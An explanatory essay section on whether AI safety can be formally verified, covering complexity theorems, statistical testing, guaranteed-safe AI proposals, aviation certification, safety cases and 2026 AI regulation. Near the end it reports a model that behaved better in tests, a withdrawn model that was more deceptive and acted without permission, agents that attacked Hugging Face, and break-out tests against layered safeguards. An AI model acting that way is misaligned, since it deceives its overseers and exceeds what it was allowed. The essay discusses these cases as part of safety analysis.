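*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), by Bergsträßer and colleagues, shows how hard verification can be in theory. For transformers in which each attention step picks out exactly one position in the text, deciding whether two of them always give the same answer is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows exponentially with the problem's size. According to Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, checking even simple properties of such transformers is equally hard. EXPSPACE-complete problems have been proven to have no fast method, which is only believed to be true of NP-complete problems.

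Real language models use soft attention, which blends many positions. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* cites an earlier proof that verification also has no fast general method for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of digits. It cites another proof that verification is undecidable for soft attention if the numbers may have any finite number of digits. Computers fix the number of digits in advance, so the second result doesn't apply to the models that people run.

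All of these theorems allow texts of any length. Real models have a limited context window, which makes the problem easier, though still intractable in the worst case. Anyone who finds a prompt that makes the model break a rule can confirm it by running the model once, so this limited problem is of the same kind as the one Katz and colleagues studied.

Others have proved similar results about alignment. According to Großmann, Agarwal also shows that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is at least as hard as satisfiability for simple layered networks. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying a system's safety is coNP-complete. This is the same difficulty Katz and colleagues found, except that they asked whether a bad input exists and Yao asks whether there is none. One bad input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but a proof of safety may have to cover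 a huge number of cases.

Yao assumes an architecture flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and asks for a verification method that works on every system it could produce. But developers need to verify only one of those systems. Yao concludes that a safety-critical AI system is a logical impossibility, because engineers would have to list every way it could fail, and people use machine learning precisely where they can't write such a list. The proofs about ACAS Xu show, however, that engineers can state a safety rule without listing every case. Yao's argument is stronger where nobody can state such a rule.

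### Small transformers and statistical bounds

Explaining how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a model is by running it on all of them.

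A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it. It only has to show that attention favours larger numbers strongly enough and that the copying works, which takes far fewer calculations than testing every combination. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs generally needed a better understanding of the model, and more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the small errors left over when the explanation didn't quite fit. These errors had no apparent pattern, so a short proof had to assume that they all lowered accuracy at once, and the resulting bound was often far below the model's real accuracy.

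Nobody has an explanation of that quality for a whole large language model, but developers can measure how often a model fails. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from its normal use produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such prompts is below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate or higher, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row would be under 5%. This method works for a model of any size and doesn't require looking inside it. Some verifiers in the competition use related methods for networks too large for an exact proof.

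A stricter standard requires more tests. Yao argues that very capable systems would need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and showing that by the same method would take about three billion tests without a failure. However large the sample, the bound applies only to prompts like the ones in it. Attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose, and users may start to do new things with a model after its release. A model might also behave better in tests than in use, which a larger sample wouldn't correct for either. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests later refused harmful prompts more often in such tests.

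### The specification gap

"Within this box, the controller never advises a left turn" translates directly into inequalities. The box sets limits on five inputs, and the rule requires that neither left turn ever has the lowest score. Nobody knows how to translate "the model does no harm" this way. A language model's inputs and outputs are text, but the harm happens to people the text may never mention.

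Großmann thinks human values can't provide a single fixed specification. People disagree about what an AI system should do. Even when they agree, it can be hard to find out what they want and to predict what an action will lead to. Their values also change, and AI systems may help change them. He warns against judging a system by results nobody could have foreseen. For example, if an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, people would probably have called that AI aligned, whatever harm transformers may do later.

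These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever write a complete specification of "aligned". People can still agree on particular prohibitions, and Großmann accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. He mentions undecidability only when discussing verification and monitoring, and his argument about values doesn't depend on it.

Even narrow rules are easy to get wrong. The ACAS Xu rule that 35 networks broke was only a line long, and experts had written it for a system with five inputs. A specification can also be right for each system but miss what many of them do together. If 1,000 trading programs each provably never sell more than €1 million of shares in an hour, together they could still sell €1 billion in an hour and cause a crash. Großmann expects many of the worst problems to arise from interactions among AI systems, people and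 institutions.

### World model, specification and verifier

Some researchers want to extend proofs to the physical world despite these difficulties. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling machines smarter than people, because even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They suggest training a neural network to do a task, then using AI to turn what it has learned into an ordinary program that comes with a proof. Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

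A superintelligence can't make a valid proof false, but it might find a way around the assumptions, as the Spectre attacks did.

Tegmark and Omohundro later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others. The paper describes a more general approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

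An insulin pump is a simple example. Suppose that, in the world model, each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 points, and nothing else lowers it. The specification requires blood sugar to stay at 4 or above. If the current reading is 10, the verifier can prove that any dose of up to 2 units is safe, since 10 − (2 × 3) = 4. A simple program, much like the judge filter, could then refuse any larger dose, so nobody would have to verify the neural network that proposes the dose.

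The British research agency ARIA took up this idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. The plan was to develop mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, and then to use AI to build a "gatekeeper" that checks another AI system's proposed actions. ARIA chose settings such as electricity networks and clinical trials, where engineers and scientists already use mathematical models.

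### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson criticises such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepts that proofs about software can be useful, but argues that a proof is about symbols and that our models of the physical world are too rough to support strong guarantees about what will happen in it. Nor can anyone measure the state of the world precisely enough to use better models, he argues. At best, we might get guarantees about approximations over short periods. None of these objections rests on undecidability.

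The insulin pump has this weakness. If the patient goes for a run, the exercise also lowers their blood sugar, and 2 units may be dangerous. The proof is still valid, but the world model is wrong because insulin is not the only thing that affects blood sugar.

One reply is to make the model more cautious. Dalrymple and his co-authors want world models to include uncertainty, even when nobody can put a probability on it. If the model allows each unit of insulin, together with any exercise, to lower blood sugar by up to 5 points, the verifier will approve at most 1.2 units. The proof now covers the run. But a patient who stays at home and responds weakly to insulin will get too little, and their blood sugar will drop only from 10 to 8.8. A wide enough margin can make almost any model safe to rely on, but the resulting system will do very little.

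Another reply is that a short-term guarantee may be enough if the system can measure again and correct itself. This suits a heater better than an insulin pump, because insulin keeps working for hours after the pump delivers it. The approach works best where actions are easy to reverse, and many of the AI actions that people fear most are hard to reverse.

Dickson also doubts that AI will solve the problem in time. AI models have become much better at writing proofs since he published his essay, but a better proof doesn't show how a particular patient will react to a drug. Finding that out requires collecting data, often slowly and from real patients.

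His objection is strongest for threats such as engineered viruses. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, we would need a model of the human body far better than any that exists. Engineers could try to prove the narrower claim that a machine for making DNA produces only sequences on an approved list. That proof would mostly concern software, as the seL4 proofs do, and would not require a model of the body. Experts would still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and new discoveries could change the answer. In Großmann's example, research on a protein interaction is harmless today but becomes dangerous knowledge when a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. The machine would keep using the outdated list until someone noticed and changed it.

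## Regulation without proof: aviation, safety cases and AI law

Regulators have always certified airliners without a proof that they are safe. Astrée proved that one Airbus program had no run-time errors, but nobody has a comparable proof about the engines, the crew or the weather. Aviation is therefore a good test of the claim that regulation can't make a system safe unless someone can guarantee its safety.

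### One failure in a billion hours

For large airliners, regulators want each kind of failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. European guidance traces this number to past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then guessed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic kinds of failure, and divided the allowance equally among them. Regulators therefore set the target by deciding how much risk to accept, and they did not require the risk to be zero.

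Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail by testing many pumps until they wear out. Software doesn't wear out. A given input either triggers a fault or doesn't, and failures seem random only because the inputs vary. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure very low failure rates by testing. For a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

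A test without failures could be shorter, but it would still take too long. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 prompts, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours requires about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

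Butler and Finelli also examined a method meant to require less testing. Engineers fix bugs one at a time, record how much rarer failures become after each fix, and assume that the trend continues. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But rarer bugs take longer to find, and for the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

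The statistician Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". This limit doesn't come from undecidability, because it applies even to programs that always halt, as long as engineers treat them as black boxes and wait for failures.

### Why spare computers aren't enough

Airliners carry several flight computers in case one fails. Suppose three computers each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving a wrong answer at a particular moment, and the system fails only if at least two are wrong together. If the computers' failures are independent, the chance that the system fails at that moment is about three in a trillion.

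But computers running the same program don't fail independently. In 1996, on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, a number in the guidance software grew too large for its variable. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

Manufacturers can instead have separate teams write different programs for the same task. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

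Short tests may not reveal this problem. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, independence implies about three joint failures in 100 million hours. If the true rate were one in 100,000 hours, that estimate would be too low by a factor of more than 300, yet a year of testing would probably still show no joint failures. Using different versions can still make a system safer, but nobody can calculate how much safer by multiplying their failure rates.

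### How regulators approve flight software

Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for evidence of how they developed and checked flight software, rather than a measurement of its failure rate. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how much damage a failure could do. It sets 71 objectives for the highest level, such as tracing the code back to written requirements. For many of these objectives, someone other than the author has to do the checking.

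One of these objectives concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose an aircraft's ground spoilers, the panels that help it slow down after landing, deploy if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or there is weight on the wheels. These three conditions have eight combinations. The standard requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself, and four tests are enough:

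| Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on wheels | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

With 20 conditions, 21 tests can be enough, although there are more than a million combinations. The standard allows most of them to go untested.

The DO-333 supplement allows manufacturers to use formal methods as evidence, so a sound analysis can replace some of the tests if the manufacturer justifies its assumptions. NASA engineers have gone further, arguing that because nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate, there is "no choice" but to develop life-critical systems with formal methods. But Butler and Finelli point out that no experiment can show whether formal methods work better than redundant versions of the software at such low failure rates, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental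 reasoning. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is feasible only for systems designed with it in mind. The seL4 group designed its system this way.

Regulators also rely on investigating accidents. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. Two aircraft crashed after false sensor readings, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes. Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors.

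Despite such failures, the risk of dying on a commercial flight has roughly halved every ten years since the late 1960s. Regulators achieved this without a proof that any aircraft was safe, but they learned much of what they know from crashes.

### Safety cases

A standard like DO-178C works best for products that engineers understand well. For less familiar systems, regulators may instead ask the operator for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for the most capable AI models and uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

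Take the agent from earlier that pays invoices. Its developer might claim that it can't lose more than €50,000, and support this with three narrower claims:

- The agent can pay only through one payment service.
- The service refuses any payment above €500 and stops after 100 payments.
- Nobody can change these limits without the approval of two managers.

Network records could support the first claim and a formal proof the second. The third depends on people, so an audit of past approvals might support it. The proof is only a partial guarantee, but the safety case shows what the proof contributes and where the argument depends on something else.

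A safety case can also be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. British law requires employers to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, this means the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

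Suppose a factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 50 people, and a new valve would reduce this to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years the valve would save 0.9 lives on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £1.8 million. The factory must fit the valve if it costs £2 million, because that isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but probably not if it costs £50 million. British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable, however expensive they are to reduce.

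This test is very demanding when applied to human extinction. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today. At £2 million per life, this would justify spending at least £16 billion. But a regulator using the test needs an estimate of how much a precaution reduces the risk, and experts are far from agreeing on one for AI.

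### What AI law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. Developers who follow it set criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers these systemic risks and the catastrophic risks that a California law addresses.

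In the United States, Congress has not passed a comparable law, so most binding rules come from the states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, California's governor signed two bills in September 2026 that set up a framework for independent evaluations and audits.

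Later that month, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, and to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A board committee oversees the arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

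OpenAI has also proposed rules for an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

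*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the proposed procedure. After the training team writes the safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The dissenting report could help prevent a repeat of the Nimrod failure, though the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company whose model they are judging.

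The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release.

These laws and proposals require tests, risk assessments, outside scrutiny and incident reports, but none requires a proof of safety. Undecidability doesn't prevent developers from complying, because none of these requirements depends on a universal checker. Compliance may still not reduce the risk enough.

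An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, but the European and New York laws allow a company to release a model without first getting a regulator's approval. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a stricter rule. Developers would have to demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI admits that applying such standards will require "some degree of judgment". Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that on the same day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight.

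### Small risks that add up

Yampolskiy could accept all of this and still hold to his premise that only complete safety is enough when humanity's existence is at stake, because nobody would be left to learn from extinction the way an airline can learn from a crash.

Another argument for his premise is that small risks add up. Suppose AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Humanity would then have a 90.5% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of surviving 100 years and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years. Any constant annual risk, however small, makes extinction almost certain eventually.

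But the risk may not be constant. If it starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total is less than 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.025% and so on, which never reaches 0.2%. The total chance of extinction depends heavily on how the yearly risk changes:

| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Total after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Halves every 10 years | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
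| Stays the same | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Doubles every 10 years | 1.4% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The arithmetic therefore shows that the risk has to fall quickly, but not that it has to be zero from the start.

A yearly risk of 0.1% can also reflect uncertainty about a single fact. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI design has a flaw that gives it a 10% chance of causing extinction each year, and a 99% chance that the design is harmless. The risk in the first year is again 0.1%, but the total risk can never exceed 1%, however long people use the design. Each year that passes safely makes it less likely that the design has the flaw.

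These totals may still be far too high. A 0.2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 16 million deaths on average, and a regulator could reasonably reject a technology on those grounds. But complete safety can't be the standard, because no option would meet it. Not building advanced AI also carries risk, since the world might then suffer a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop.

### Whether AI could follow aviation

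Flying became safer at about the rate in the table's second row, but that rate is per flight. If the risk per flight halves over a decade while the number of flights doubles, there are as many crashes as before. AI use may well grow faster than that, so the risk per use would have to fall faster too.

There are some reasons to expect it to fall. Developers learn from incidents, much as airlines do. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI restructured its research systems, and it now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can also correct it for all users at once, whereas airlines have to modify their aircraft one by one.

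However, aircraft designs change slowly, so decades of experience with one design remain relevant. AI models change every few months, and a newer one isn't necessarily safer, so a good record for one model is weak evidence about the next. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, the newer model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI caught this in testing.

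AI safety also involves adversaries, and the adversary may be a user or the model itself. Aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours covers faults but not bombs or hijackers. Airlines deal with those by searching passengers and locking cockpit doors.

OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any single one. If three layers each failed independently once in 100 attempts, all three would fail together once in a million. But a model capable enough to get through one layer is more likely to get through the others. OpenAI tests the layers together by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, but those tests can't show how the layers would hold up against a more capable future model.

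Learning from accidents is the hardest part of aviation safety to transfer to AI. Investigators can use incidents like the Hugging Face attack to find weaknesses, but not to measure the rate of an event that has never happened. Aviation shows that regulators can make a dangerous technology very safe without proof, when designs change slowly and people survive to learn from the failures. The pace of change in AI depends partly on policy, since a law could require longer testing or a certificate before release. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, thinks the company moves from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care. In The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he says that leading AI companies need the kind of redundancy found in nuclear plants and busy airports, but that regulations and new laws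 alone won't be enough.

### Institutions and bans

Großmann accepts that the theorems about verification are worst-case results, and agrees that many uses of AI don't require perfect behaviour. But he is concerned about scale, because a model that handles 100 million requests a day and fails once in a million will fail 100 times a day. He adds that an AI system able to copy itself could spread a single failure to many other systems, and that competition may favour performance over alignment.

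He concludes that AI safety is continuing work rather than a problem to be solved once. Waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that are already necessary, so he wants to spend resources now on making institutions more resilient. For example, a public office may cope with objections that people write by hand, but not with thousands that AI systems produce at almost no cost. Each objection may be lawful and harmless, so checking them one at a time gives no grounds for blocking any. Großmann suggests that the office and the AI developers work together to limit the damage. He also wants anyone who deploys an AI agent, or gives it resources, to remain identifiable and accountable.

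This is good advice for harms that institutions can notice and repair, but it helps less with extinction. Großmann replies that nobody can identify every catastrophic risk in advance. That is a reason for broad precautions, but it doesn't show that institutions will handle unforeseen risks better than technical safeguards. Institutions also depend on technical work. For example, an auditor can check that an agent stops after 100 payments only if someone has built a payment counter.

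Yampolskiy doesn't think impossibility results make regulation pointless either. In the passage Berlinski quotes about effort making AI safer, Yampolskiy compares AI safety researchers to mathematicians, who kept working after Gödel published his theorem. He also thinks governments should consider limited moratoriums and even partial bans on some kinds of AI.

A regulator can ban a type of system without determining whether each example is dangerous, just as a checker that rejects every program never approves an unsafe one. To ban a type well, governments would have to define it, detect anyone who builds it secretly and decide which benefits are worth giving up.
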